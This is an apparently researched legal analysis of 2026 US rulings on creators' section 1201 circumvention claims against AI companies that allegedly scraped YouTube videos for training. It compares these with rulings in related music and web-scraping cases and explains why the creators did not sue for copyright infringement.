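The judge could have denied the motion to dismiss without rejecting Apple's reading of the statute on every point. A judge can also deny such a motion because it depends on disputed facts, such as whether YouTube's servers send a file to anyone who has its address. He also didn't have to accept that all five measures control access. If the rolling cipher was enough for the claim to proceed, for example, he could have ruled against Apple even if he doubted that IP blocking controls access.

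Apple did not ask Seeborg to limit the remedies. Its second motion, the one he decided, omitted its earlier request to strike part of what the creators wanted, so Apple can still object to particular remedies later.

### Legal effect

The ruling came from a federal trial judge, so it is not binding precedent, even for other judges in the same district, though they may find it persuasive.

The federal rules also let Seeborg revise this order at any time before final judgment. Apple can repeat its legal arguments in a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide a case without a trial because the evidence leaves no important fact in dispute. By then the creators will need evidence for what they have so far only alleged, including their claim "on information and belief" that Apple used yt-dlp.

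Even if the creators win on every point, the case will not decide whether training an AI model on their videos infringes copyright, because they did not bring that claim. The October ruling also does not approve a class. The creators have to ask for that separately, under a different rule, with evidence that their claims are similar enough to try together.

### Apple's answer and a possible early appeal

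Under the federal rules, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss has 14 days to answer the complaint, unless the court sets a different deadline. That gave Apple until 23 October 2026. The defendant must admit or deny each allegation, or state that it doesn't know enough to do either. Failing to deny an allegation generally counts as admitting it. Apple would find it hard to claim that it doesn't know how its own researchers obtained Panda-70M's videos, but it could deny the creators' account or admit only parts of it.

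Apple has no automatic right to an immediate appeal, because the ruling did not end the case. Under section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code, Seeborg could allow an early appeal if he certified that the order involves a controlling question of law, that there is substantial ground for disagreement about it, and that an immediate appeal could end the case sooner. The Ninth Circuit could still refuse to hear the appeal.

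The meaning of "access" in section 1201(a) is a plausible candidate for an early appeal. It is a question of law that could end the case, and the court in *Hattler v. Ashton* took a view close to Apple's. But the parties also disagree about what YouTube's servers require before they release a file, and an appeals court might want evidence on that before deciding whether the statute covers it.

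## Rulings in other suits by video creators

Between August and early November 2026, four federal judges refused to dismiss claims that a company had bypassed YouTube's technical measures to collect videos for AI training. Seeborg's ruling against Apple was the third. The others concerned Snap, ByteDance and Runway, a New York company that makes video generators.

### The suits so far

Ted Entertainment, Fisher and Golfholics first sued Nvidia, in 2025. That December they sued ByteDance and Meta on the same day, according to *Ted Entertainment v. Meta* on the site ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The site had counted 72 copyright suits against AI companies in US courts by then. The creators' suit against Snap a month later was the 75th. They sued both Apple and OpenAI on 3 April 2026, and they are also suing Amazon in Seattle. Other creators are suing Runway.

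| Defendant | Court and judge | Filed | Model or data at issue | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | N.D. California, Edward Davila | 2025 | Generative AI | Motion to dismiss filed early 2026; no reported ruling |
| ByteDance | N.D. California, Jacqueline Scott Corley | 23 December 2025 | MagicVideo; over 100 million clips | Dismissal refused 2 October 2026 |
| Meta | N.D. California | 23 December 2025 | Generative AI | No reported ruling |
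| Snap | C.D. California, André Birotte | 23 January 2026 | Models that make video from text or images | Dismissal refused 19 August 2026 |
| Apple | N.D. California, Richard Seeborg | 3 April 2026 | STIV; Panda-70M | Dismissal refused 9 October 2026 |
| OpenAI | N.D. California, Beth Labson Freeman | 3 April 2026 | Sora; Panda-70M and three other datasets | Hearing set for 17 December 2026 |
| Amazon | W.D. Washington, Jamal Whitehead | 2026 | Nova Reel | Second motion to dismiss filed 28 July 2026; no reported ruling |
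| Runway | New York federal court, probably Lewis Kaplan | 2026 | Runway's video generators | Dismissal refused, reported 3 November 2026 |

Federal courts in California and Washington State must follow the Ninth Circuit, so *MDY* and *VidAngel* bind every judge in the table except the one in New York.

### Snap

Birotte's ruling against Snap came first and most resembles Apple's case, with the same plaintiffs and the same five measures. MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reported that the ruling covers models that create videos from text or images. Snap's researchers had built Panda-70M from YouTube videos, so it was harder for Snap than for most defendants to deny handling them.

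Snap argued, as Apple later did, that a video anyone can watch has no access control, because ordinary viewers never see a barrier. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), the creators' brief in the OpenAI case, describes Birotte's answer.

Birotte found that the statute's definition of an access control doesn't require the viewer to do anything consciously. On the facts alleged, YouTube's player supplies what the definition requires, and the servers check it before releasing any video. Birotte called these barriers "modest" but wrote that "they are barriers nonetheless". His conclusion follows from the Ninth Circuit's statement in *MDY* that a measure needs to provide only some degree of control.

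Although the videos are public, in his view YouTube's measures allow access only through its "authorized streaming architecture", and free viewing through that system does not show that the works are "technologically unrestricted".

This reasoning applies to the three checks made on every viewing, but not to IP blocking and CAPTCHAs. For those, Birotte relied on the passage in *MDY* about revoking access after a later check. He concluded that the creators had adequately alleged that all five measures were access controls. Snap had also disputed how the measures work and how effective they are, but Birotte left those questions to be decided later on the evidence.

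Eight days later, ByteDance, which was waiting for a decision on its own motion, told Corley that Birotte had got the law wrong. Its *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that he treated YouTube's architecture as a whole instead of testing each measure. The creators say he analyzed the five measures separately. ByteDance's criticism seems overstated, since its own brief cites what he wrote specifically about the rolling cipher.

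ByteDance also argued that Birotte had confused access to a work with the way a website delivers it. Its lawyers wrote that a lock on a cinema's projection booth keeps the audience away from the reel, but nobody would say it controls access to the film, which the audience is watching.

The comparison to a projection booth does not help ByteDance much. A cinema audience can watch the film while the booth stays locked, but the creators allege that no one can watch a YouTube video until the player has passed the checks. A locked booth with a copy of the film inside also resembles the locked room in the House committee's 1998 comparison.

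ByteDance and Apple both objected that if tying viewing to an authorized player is enough to make a download block an access control, hardly any streaming site's block would be only a copy control. Birotte does not answer this objection, at least in the passages the parties quote.

In a second suit against Snap, *Chmura v. Snap* (2026), the plaintiff similarly claims that nobody could collect files on the scale of modern AI training without bypassing YouTube's controls. Birotte has since combined the two suits and appointed two lawyers to lead them for the proposed class, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment v. Snap*.

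### ByteDance: harm

Corley ruled on Friday 2 October, eight days after the scheduled hearing and a week before Seeborg did. According to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026), the case concerns models such as MagicVideo, which turns text and images into video. She had to decide whether the alleged circumvention had harmed the creators, a question Apple did not raise in its motion.

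A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, meaning an actual injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. ByteDance argued that any harm to the creators from losing control of their videos came from copying the videos and training on them, and the creators had not sued over either. The Ninth Circuit held in *MDY* that getting past a measure is a separate wrong from infringement, so in ByteDance's view it must also cause a separate injury.

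The creators had listed six kinds of loss. ByteDance grouped four of them together because they depend on people watching:

- advertising revenue;
- a share of the fees from YouTube's Premium subscribers;
- progress toward joining YouTube's Partner Program, through which creators earn money;
- promotion by YouTube's recommendation algorithm.

ByteDance's lawyers argued that a program collecting files is not an audience. They said it watches no advertisements and doesn't stop anyone else from watching the same video. They also argued that the creators had not plausibly claimed that ByteDance would have watched more than 100 million clips in YouTube's player if it could not get around the measures.

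The fifth loss the creators claimed was harm to the market for the videos. They said ByteDance had downloaded files it should have paid for, and in their brief they described the loss as a licensing fee. ByteDance answered that the complaint identified no market in licenses to train AI on these videos, no comparable deal and no price. It argued that the sixth loss, "loss of control", was the same licensing claim under another name.

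The creators replied that none of these losses would have happened if ByteDance had not first got past YouTube's measures. Corley accepted that they had plausibly alleged harm, Law360 reported. Its summary does not specify which of the six losses she relied on, and one injury can be enough to give a plaintiff standing for a particular form of relief.

ByteDance had the better argument about lost views. A company that wants training data would not have watched the golf videos as an ordinary viewer, and the creators' revenue from real viewers would have been the same either way. The licensing theory is much stronger. If YouTube's measures had held, ByteDance would have had to ask for the files or do without them, and a request has some value to whoever can grant it. It is also artificial to separate the circumvention from the taking of the files, because both contribute to the creators' loss.

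The creators can plausibly allege harm by saying that a license for a few hundred videos would have cost something, but they will find it much harder to prove how much.

### ByteDance: the measures

Corley also held that the creators had adequately alleged that YouTube had access controls and that these were circumvented, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Ted Entertainment v. Bytedance*. Law360 described the second finding more narrowly, as covering "at least some" of YouTube's protections. Corley may have doubted some of the five protections or seen no need to decide on all of them, since one is enough for the claim to continue.

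ByteDance had addressed each measure separately, and its best argument concerned CAPTCHAs. It accepted that a CAPTCHA can control access when everyone must pass it, as the Ticketmaster court had found. But on YouTube, its lawyers wrote, two programs can request the same video and only one of them may get a CAPTCHA. They concluded that the CAPTCHA is a response to behavior, not a condition of seeing any particular video.

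That is a fair description of how the creators say CAPTCHAs work, but it proves less than ByteDance wanted, because a program that is given a CAPTCHA must still pass it to get access to the video. However, ByteDance only needed to show that the creators had not alleged that the company encountered a CAPTCHA, and their complaint was weaker on that point.

Corley's earlier decision in *CDK Global v. Tekion* (2025) bears on IP blocking. She let a software company pursue a section 1201(a) claim over a system that admitted only approved networks. The creators say YouTube's blocking is "in the same vein", but YouTube admits everyone it has not blocked. CDK's system fits the statute's definition better because users needed an approved connection to get in.

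*CDK* is also weak support on public access because, as ByteDance noted, private networks and firewalls protected CDK's software, and the public could not use it at all.

ByteDance's last objection was that the creators had not identified which measure protected which video at the time, or which tool ByteDance used, since they named yt-dlp only as an example. Corley let the claim proceed, which means she found the complaint specific enough. *Cordova v. Huneault* (2026), from the same district, supports that finding. The court there held that a plaintiff need not name the circumvention tool or the date of its use.

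*Cordova* shows that this rule applies beyond AI companies. One YouTube creator sued another over clips used in reaction videos, and the court accepted that measures restricting access to downloadable files can support a section 1201(a) claim. The Kleins, who once helped establish fair use for such videos, now rely on *Cordova*. Fair use may protect the finished reaction video, but under *Cordova*'s reasoning it would not necessarily excuse the way its maker obtained the clips.

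### Runway

A federal judge in New York also refused to dismiss a proposed class action by YouTube users who accuse Runway of scraping their videos to train its AI. The judge found the allegations sufficient for now, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

Law360's summary of the November decision gives no names, but the judge was probably Lewis Kaplan, and the plaintiffs probably include two businesses, Ace Cam and Businessing LLC. Kaplan had earlier combined their suits against Runway and appointed lawyers to lead them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Kaplan*. Law360's summary also does not explain how the judge dealt with the distinction between access and copying.

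At least one more creator has sued Runway. In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), David Vance Gardner, who publishes original videos on YouTube and lives in Los Angeles County, accuses the company of extracting creators' work without permission. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) describes a 27 February complaint in which a creator accused Runway of using a video-downloading program to get past measures controlling both "access to and copying of" YouTube videos. Section 1201 forbids getting past measures that control access, but not those that control copying.

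The Runway result matters more than the short reports suggest, because *MDY* and *VidAngel* don't bind a judge in New York. New York trial courts also decided *I.M.S.* and *World Cable*, which Apple cites for the rule that misusing a valid means of access is not circumvention. Runway had the most favorable precedents of the four defendants on that point and still lost. Without the judge's reasons, it is unclear whether he rejected those cases, distinguished them or left the issue for later.

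### The cases still waiting

Freeman has scheduled the next hearing, on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, for 17 December. The creators already lead their argument with the Snap ruling.

The creators' evidence against OpenAI is weaker than their evidence against Apple. Apple's researchers named Panda-70M in a published paper, while OpenAI said only that it trained Sora on "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls". From that phrase the creators infer that OpenAI used four well-known collections: HD-VILA-100M, HD-VG-130M, Panda-70M and HowTo100M. It is reasonable to infer that OpenAI used some of these, but they can't be sure of any particular one. OpenAI first showed Sora to the public in February 2024, about two weeks before Snap's researchers posted their paper on Panda-70M, so that early version probably did not depend on Panda-70M's public list, though later versions could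 have.

OpenAI has also argued that YouTube's measures may not have existed when OpenAI collected the videos, a defense the Apple filings discuss only briefly. As Ted Entertainment points out, the complaint alleges that YouTube applied the measures automatically when the creators published their work. That allegation should be enough for now, but the creators will need dates later, as they will against Apple.

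OpenAI also makes several factual claims. It says that it never encountered a CAPTCHA when retrieving these creators' videos, that YouTube's IP controls only slowed requests, and that a sophisticated user of an ordinary browser can find the address of a video file despite the rolling cipher. The creators respond, correctly, that a judge cannot accept any of these claims on a motion to dismiss.

The claim about the browser could matter once there is evidence. A browser that is playing a video must have a working address for it, and a user with the right tools may be able to read that address. This would not show a way around the cipher, because YouTube's player would already have unscrambled the address. But it would weaken the idea that viewers can never see the file address, and it would make the cipher look more like an inconvenience for downloaders than a barrier to the work.

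**Amazon** has challenged the evidence most directly. According to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*, Amazon said in its first motion to dismiss that the creators' case was "entirely speculative" because they had not linked its video model, Nova Reel, to particular datasets. The creators amended their complaint, and Amazon moved to dismiss again on 28 July, the day Apple filed its own second motion. Amazon also argues in *Defendant's Motion to Dismiss First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the creators lost their claim by conceding that the videos are publicly accessible.

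Three California judges have now rejected the second argument in some form, so Amazon has a better chance with the first. A judge could agree with Birotte about all of YouTube's measures and still dismiss the case because nothing connects Amazon to these plaintiffs' videos. The federal court for the Northern District of California dismissed a copyright claim on similar grounds in *Tanzer v. Adobe*, the day after the Snap ruling. The plaintiffs had not alleged facts from which the court could infer that Adobe had trained the AI model in question on their works.

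The creators sued Nvidia first, and it has waited longest for a ruling. NVIDIA's *Motion to Dismiss for Failure to State a Claim* (2026) asked Davila early that year to dismiss the case. Meta has been a defendant for almost as long. When Seeborg ruled in October, ChatGPT Is Eating the World described his opinion as consistent with two other recent decisions involving Ted Entertainment, evidently those in the Snap and ByteDance cases. This suggests that neither Davila nor the judge in the Meta case had decided the question by then.

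### Google

Google has also trained AI on video, and it has the largest collection in the world on its own servers. A circumvention claim against Google is weak, however, because its engineers can presumably copy a file from storage without making the kind of request that YouTube's checks govern.

The creators could argue that Google lacked *their* permission, because the statute refers to the copyright owner's authority. They say in the ByteDance case that they "delegated technical implementation of access controls to YouTube", which might suggest that YouTube controls access on their behalf. But Google would be using its own access, much as a storage company that enters a customer's unit with its own key has not picked the lock, even if it had no permission to enter. The natural claims against Google are breach of contract and copyright infringement. Both would depend largely on whether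 the license that creators give YouTube when they upload a video covers AI training.

No court appears to have tested this in a creator's suit. David Millette, a YouTube creator, sued Google, Nvidia and OpenAI before the Kleins sued anyone, but he voluntarily dropped the cases against Google and Nvidia, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026). Those dismissals don't show whether his claims were valid.

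If the creators win all seven of their suits, Google's competitors will need permission to collect YouTube videos in bulk, but the legality of Google's own use of those videos will not change.

### Rulings for defendants

As of late August 2026, ByteDance's lawyers had cited no ruling in favor of another company accused of ripping YouTube videos, although one would have helped their case. They argued that the courts in five recent YouTube cases had decided the access question wrongly, and relied on *Hattler* and *Lasica*.

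*Hattler*, the closer of the two, has become less useful to defendants with each new decision. The three California judges cannot have fully adopted its approach, which would have ended each case. Ted Entertainment has also found a passage in *Hattler* that supports its side. The court compared the situation to a locked house and wrote that letting people approach the front door is not consent to their "manipulating the lock".

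AI companies have defeated circumvention claims over a different kind of measure, one that does not block access. A New York court dismissed the claim against OpenAI over the robots.txt file, as Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) explains.

### How much the agreement is worth

The four rulings agree that a company cannot get a claim of this kind dismissed just by showing that anyone can watch the videos, which was the point that mattered most to Apple. The remaining motions in California will probably come out the same way on this point. Judges Freeman, Davila and Whitehead are free to disagree, but they must follow the same Ninth Circuit precedents and would have to explain why three other judges misread those precedents.

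The judges agreed less about the measures than the results suggest. Birotte accepted all five. Corley accepted at least some, and the reports of the Apple and Runway decisions do not specify any. The rolling cipher, on which the creators' case is strongest, is the measure the judges are most likely to have all accepted. Only Birotte is known to have accepted IP blocking, the weakest of the five.

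The rulings are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. The three California judges read nearly the same description of YouTube, written for the same plaintiffs, and had to assume it was true. Their rulings show that the creators' legal theory is sound if YouTube's system works as the creators describe, but provide no independent evidence that it does.

For the same reason, the cases may well succeed or fail together once evidence comes in. Every court will need Google's engineers to explain whether the servers release a file without a valid signature. If the servers do, the cipher claim will be hard to sustain against any defendant. Otherwise, each company will have to rely on its own facts, such as which program it used and when.

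Rulings in these suits pose more risk to the creators than to the defendants. Under *issue preclusion*, a party that fully litigates a question and loses can be barred from raising it again, even against a new opponent. If a final ruling against Ted Entertainment holds that the cipher does not control access, the other defendants can try to hold the company to that result. A win over Snap would not bind Apple in the same way, because Apple was not a party and has had no chance to contest the evidence.

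Proof of the download may not settle the matter either. In the record companies' suit against Suno, discovery had established that the company used yt-dlp and a related program on YouTube, but the judge still declined to decide whether those tools circumvent the cipher. ByteDance quotes his remark that they might "fall in a gray area in between" using an authorized process and bypassing it. If Apple's engineers used the same software, Seeborg would face the question that the judge in the Suno case left open.

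## Rulings in music and web-scraping cases

Litigation over YouTube's protections began years before the Kleins sued an AI company. A website that saves YouTube videos, another YouTube creator and the major record companies have all taken part. A publisher, a discussion site and Google itself have also sued under section 1201 over other barriers to scraping, and those cases show more clearly what a barrier must do to qualify for protection.

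### A stream ripper asks for a ruling

Yout.com is a stream ripper, a service that saves files from streaming-only sites. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record companies' trade group, sent notices that led Google to remove many of Yout's links from its search results, and Yout's advertising revenue fell. In 2020 Yout sued the RIAA in Connecticut for a declaration that its service does not break the ban on circumvention, as Van der Sar recounts in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers* (2025).

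Judge Stefan Underhill ruled against Yout in 2022, concluding that it had not shown that its service does not circumvent YouTube's measures. As the plaintiff, Yout had to describe a plausibly lawful service. An AI company in Apple's position does not have that burden.

Underhill reached his conclusion without assuming that YouTube encrypts anything. According to Yout's appeal brief (Yout, 2025), he accepted for the purposes of the motion that the videos are publicly accessible and have no secret key like a DVD's. Apple relies on nearly the same facts. Yout objects that Underhill found an access control before either side had gathered evidence. The objection has some merit, because two later judges thought they needed evidence to classify the cipher.

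### Clips in reaction videos

The next ruling came from Seeborg's district on 23 January 2026. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a YouTube creator accused others of copying and reposting his public videos. He alleged that the rolling cipher keeps changing the signatures in a video's streaming address, and that ripping tools and browser extensions can recover the address anyway.

Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi let the circumvention claim proceed. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes her describing the cipher as "designed to prevent unauthorized downloading" and accepting that it could control access. Apple would say that the quoted words describe a copy control. DeMarchi held only that Cordova had alleged enough, so the defendants can still contest how the cipher works.

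McCarthy (2026), in *This Week in the "DMCA Eating Copyright Law"*, criticizes DeMarchi for never asking what would stop a website from turning any technical inconvenience into an access control. He notes that most modern sites deliver their pages through signed addresses, changing tokens and rate limits. If all of these count as access controls, much ordinary data collection becomes circumvention. McCarthy also faults her for ignoring *Chamberlain* and a similar decision, which tied section 1201 more closely to infringement. That omission is easier to defend, because the Ninth Circuit declined to follow *Chamberlain* in *MDY*, which binds her. The other courts have begun to answer his question about limits.

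### Udio

Sony Music and other record companies accuse Uncharted Labs of taking recordings from YouTube with yt-dlp to train its music generator, Udio. Udio (2025) argued in its October motion that the companies had themselves described the cipher as a copy control. It added that the only decision against it, presumably Underhill's, had failed to address the difference between the two kinds of measure.

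Judge Alvin Hellerstein, in New York, denied the motion on 15 April 2026 without settling the point. In his *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, he wrote that the complaint did not explain YouTube's measures well enough to classify them or to decide whether their differences from DVD encryption matter. He still found it plausible that the measures "regulate access" to YouTube's content.

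It is unusual for a vague complaint to succeed this way, because gaps usually count against the party that wrote it. This also makes the ruling a weak precedent. Loeb & Loeb say it rejected Udio's argument based on the DVD cases, but Hellerstein's order mentions those cases only as ones the record companies had cited. The creators can cite the result against Apple, but the order contains almost no reasoning to support it.

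### Suno

The reasoning came four months later, in the record companies' case against Suno, another music generator. The companies first sued Suno only for infringement. During discovery they asked in writing how it acquired its training data, and in May 2025 Suno answered that it had downloaded audio from YouTube. The companies then asked to add a circumvention claim. Judge Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, gave permission on 18 August 2026, the day before the Snap ruling. He had to apply the same test as on a motion to dismiss, because a court does not let a plaintiff add a claim that would be dismissed.

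Suno called YouTube "the paradigmatic online platform" whose content anyone can reach without circumventing anything. Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, answered that a measure can control access even though many people have authorized access. He wrote that, by Suno's logic, DVD encryption would stop being an access control if the studios gave away a licensed player with every disc.

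That is a good reply to the objection that YouTube's player is free, but a weaker reply to the objection that YouTube also gives away the key.

Saylor also accepted the limit in *Lexmark* that a measure does not control access if people can readily reach the work another way, but he saw no suggestion that they could reach the recordings that way. The record companies had not explained how YouTube's player uses the cipher, so he inferred that the player must unscramble the file address before playing anything. The creators suing Apple allege this requirement directly.

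Saylor wrote that in *MDY* the Ninth Circuit found Blizzard's measure was not an access control because there was another way to reach the content. That is true of the game's individual images and sounds, but he did not mention that the court found the measure did control access to the live game.

The rest of Saylor's reasoning helps Apple more than the creators' short quotation suggests. He held that a person who uses the authorized process does not circumvent it, even without permission to use it. He declined to say whether yt-dlp uses the process or circumvents it, because it might work by using a key that YouTube had issued. But his reading of *VidAngel* points toward circumvention. He wrote that VidAngel circumvented the discs' encryption because it used third-party software instead of a licensed player, and yt-dlp is also third-party software.

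### A request on a website

AI companies have had more success when the barrier was only a written instruction. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, IGN and Mashable, has no paywall on most of its articles. It used robots.txt files to instruct OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, not to access its sites, and alleged that the crawler copied the articles anyway.

Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the circumvention claim on 15 December 2025. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2025) compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, which does not control access to a lawn. A crawler can get past robots.txt by disregarding the request, without supplying any information or going through any process.

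Stein gave a second, broader reason. Even if the file were an access control, he wrote, OpenAI had not circumvented it, because circumvention requires an action that "disables or voids" the measure.

In a footnote, he distinguished a 2007 Pennsylvania case in which a robots.txt file did count as a technological measure. In that case, the file would have prevented a user from viewing an archived website through the Wayback Machine, an online archive of old web pages. Whether a robots.txt file counts as a technological measure can therefore depend on whether a system enforces it.

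### One barrier in two courts

Google's SearchGuard is much closer to YouTube's measures. Google introduced it in January 2025 to keep automated programs from collecting its search results. When a query arrives from an unfamiliar source, SearchGuard sends back a small program that must run and return information about the browser and its user. An ordinary browser does this without the person noticing, but an automated program that cannot do it gets no results.

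SerpApi sells search results that it collects automatically from Google. Google sued in December 2025, alleging that SerpApi disguises its queries as human ones, completes a challenge once, and passes the resulting authorization to other browsers that never completed it. Unlike in the YouTube suits, Google itself went to court to defend its barrier.

Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of Seeborg's district, dismissed Google's suit on 20 July 2026. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), Google had admitted that many results pages contain no copyrighted content. She permanently dismissed the part of the suit covering those pages, because section 1201 does not protect a barrier around uncopyrighted material. Other pages include licensed images, but Google had not alleged facts showing that the images' owners authorized SearchGuard. She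 let Google try again on those pages.

Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August that named four sources of permission, including its license with Reddit and its own privacy policy. Gonzalez Rogers rejected all four on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). She gave Google until 30 November to amend again, or the dismissal would become final. She did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful, as Schwartz points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026).

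Neither defect affects the creators much. Copyright plainly protects their podcasts and golf lessons, and the people who made them are the ones suing. Matt Fisher can testify about his own videos, whereas Google had to prove what other people had authorized. The creators will still need more than a bare statement that they authorized YouTube's measures, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted that an owner's permission need not be a written contract.

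She also found that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi circumvented SearchGuard. Apple calls this finding unnecessary to her decision, and Apple is right that she would have dismissed the case anyway. The finding is still a problem for Apple, because SerpApi allegedly shared genuine authorization. If that can be circumvention, so can reusing a genuine proof-of-origin token outside the player session that produced it.

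Reddit sued SerpApi in New York over the same barrier. Google displays Reddit posts in its search results. Reddit (2025) alleged that SerpApi and two other companies had taken almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025, or roughly 2,400 a second. Reddit also sued Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used SerpApi's tool to get material for its answers.

In July 2026, after the first ruling against Google, the New York court let most of Reddit's section 1201 claims proceed. It rejected the argument that a barrier cannot control access if people can read the same text freely. According to Loeb & Loeb, the court compared such a barrier to a facial-recognition lock that opens a house to residents but not to other visitors. The comparison fits the creators' account, in which YouTube admits the official player and refuses other software.

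The court also held that Perplexity could be liable for circumvention even though SerpApi made the tool, because Perplexity allegedly set the terms of the queries and ran them. On this reasoning, the fact that volunteers wrote yt-dlp would not help Apple.

### Between asking and stopping

Stein's lawn sign comparison suggests a rough test for any barrier, which is whether a program that ignores it can still get all the content. If it can, the barrier is only a request to stay out. A barrier meets the central part of the statute's definition if the program gets nothing until it supplies a code or completes a process. The table applies this test to YouTube's five measures as the creators describe them, with robots.txt and SearchGuard for comparison.

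| Barrier | What a program gets if it ignores the barrier | Where that puts it |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Everything | A request |
| SearchGuard | Nothing | A technical stop |
| Rolling cipher | Nothing, if the servers insist on the conversion | A technical stop, subject to evidence |
| Proof-of-origin token | Nothing, or a degraded response | A stop only where the servers refuse |
| Short-lived address | The video until the link expires | A stop, but one that a new link removes |
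| Blocking and rate limits | Everything up to the threshold, then slower service or a refusal | A request below the threshold, a stop after a block |
| CAPTCHA | Everything until a test appears, then nothing | A stop once it appears |

The proof-of-origin tokens most closely resemble SearchGuard, since both require the visitor's software to prove something about itself without the visitor having to do anything. The resemblance holds only if YouTube's servers refused requests without a token.

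The SerpApi rulings offer limited guidance on IP blocking. Both courts accepted that disguising or rotating a program's identity can be circumvention, but SerpApi allegedly did so to get through a challenge that every unfamiliar browser had to answer. A limit on the number of requests involves no such challenge, so the Copyright Office's 2024 view of rate limits is compatible with both decisions. Under this test, Apple bypassed a technical barrier only if it returned from a new IP address after YouTube had blocked an old one.

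CAPTCHAs formed part of SearchGuard too, so the New York ruling adds to the older Ticketmaster decisions in treating them as access controls.

### Where the courts disagree

The judges disagree most sharply over what counts as circumvention. Stein required an action that disables or voids a measure. Another judge in his district and Gonzalez Rogers in California found it enough that SerpApi had allegedly fooled SearchGuard, even though SearchGuard kept running normally. Stein did not need such a strict rule to dismiss Ziff Davis's claim, because OpenAI had allegedly done nothing except ignore a file. If other judges adopt his wording anyway, Apple can argue that yt-dlp leaves YouTube's cipher working as before.

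Saylor's distinction doesn't settle this either. A shared SearchGuard authorization is genuine but used by someone it wasn't issued to, much like the borrowed password in *I.M.S.*, which he cited with approval. A court can reconcile the two as it can for YouTube's tokens, because a completed SearchGuard challenge, unlike a password, is meant to show something about the browser that completed it.

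The courts have also reached different results on whether copyright owners authorized the protective measure. The New York court found it plausible that Reddit had authorized SearchGuard through its agreements with its users and with Google. It held that an owner need only authorize protective measures in general, not the specific one used. Gonzalez Rogers later found that the Reddit license did not show that owners had authorized SearchGuard. The results may differ because Google and Reddit made different allegations, rather than because the courts read the law differently. The New York approach suits the creators better, because few people who upload videos to YouTube know what a proof-of-origin token is.

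One part of the Reddit ruling favors Apple. The court dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls who gets the content, not what they do with it afterward. It warned that merging section 1201(b) with the statute's access-control provision would contradict the statute's text and structure. DeMarchi came close to doing that when she treated, with little explanation, a measure against downloading as an access control.

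### The appeal that could settle the question

As of 5 December 2026, no federal appeals court is known to have decided whether YouTube's measures are access controls. The case closest to producing such a decision is Yout's appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, in New York. The judges heard argument on 5 February 2024, and one of them said the case had "big stakes", according to Law360's *Yout LLC v. Recording Industry Association of America, Inc*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the software platform GitHub support Yout.

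In late 2025, the AI music companies Suno and Udio filed *Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2025), which addressed the appeal without formally supporting either side. The RIAA and Yout filed responses that November. In April 2026, the two sides wrote to the court about whether a Supreme Court ruling on contributory infringement mattered to the case. According to Complete Music Update (2026), the RIAA said it did not, because the case is about circumvention.

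The Ninth Circuit issued a DMCA decision in September 2026 on section 1202, which protects information such as an author's name, not access controls. Mullin (2026) describes it in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* as a refusal to stretch a narrow provision. The decision does not change what *MDY* and *VidAngel* require of Seeborg.

A Second Circuit ruling on the cipher would bind the New York judges in the Udio and Runway cases. It would not bind Seeborg, but he would have to take it seriously because it would be the first appellate opinion on YouTube's own system. The court could also decide only that Underhill should have let Yout gather evidence before ruling, which would send the case back to Connecticut without classifying the cipher.

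## Why the creators did not sue for copyright infringement

The creators accuse Apple only of circumventing YouTube's technical measures, while the record companies suing Suno and Udio also allege copyright infringement. To sue for infringement, the creators would have had to register their videos first, and Apple could have argued that training an AI model is fair use. Neither obstacle clearly applies to a claim under section 1201(a).

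### Registration

Copyright in a video begins when someone records it, but section 411(a) of the Copyright Act generally bars the owner of a US work from suing for infringement until the Copyright Office has registered the work. The Supreme Court held in *Fourth Estate v. Wall-Street.com* (2019) that applying for registration is not enough.

Some judges in Seeborg's district apply the rule strictly. *Schneider v. YouTube, LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, notes that they don't let a plaintiff who sued too early register the work and then amend the complaint.

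In the April complaint, Ted Entertainment says most YouTube videos are unregistered. It alleges that all three plaintiffs own valid copyrights, but the body of the complaint mentions no registration for any of their videos.

The plaintiffs could have registered all 508 of their videos in Panda-70M before suing for infringement. At the 2025 online fee of $65 per video, this would have cost about $33,000, though registering so late would have ruled out statutory damages. The registration requirement is a much bigger problem for the proposed class, which the plaintiffs estimate at thousands of people, most of whom have probably never registered a video.

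The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much registration can matter. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had taken from pirate sites. It had downloaded more than seven million copies, but the settlement covered only about 480,000 books, partly because the class was limited to books registered in time.

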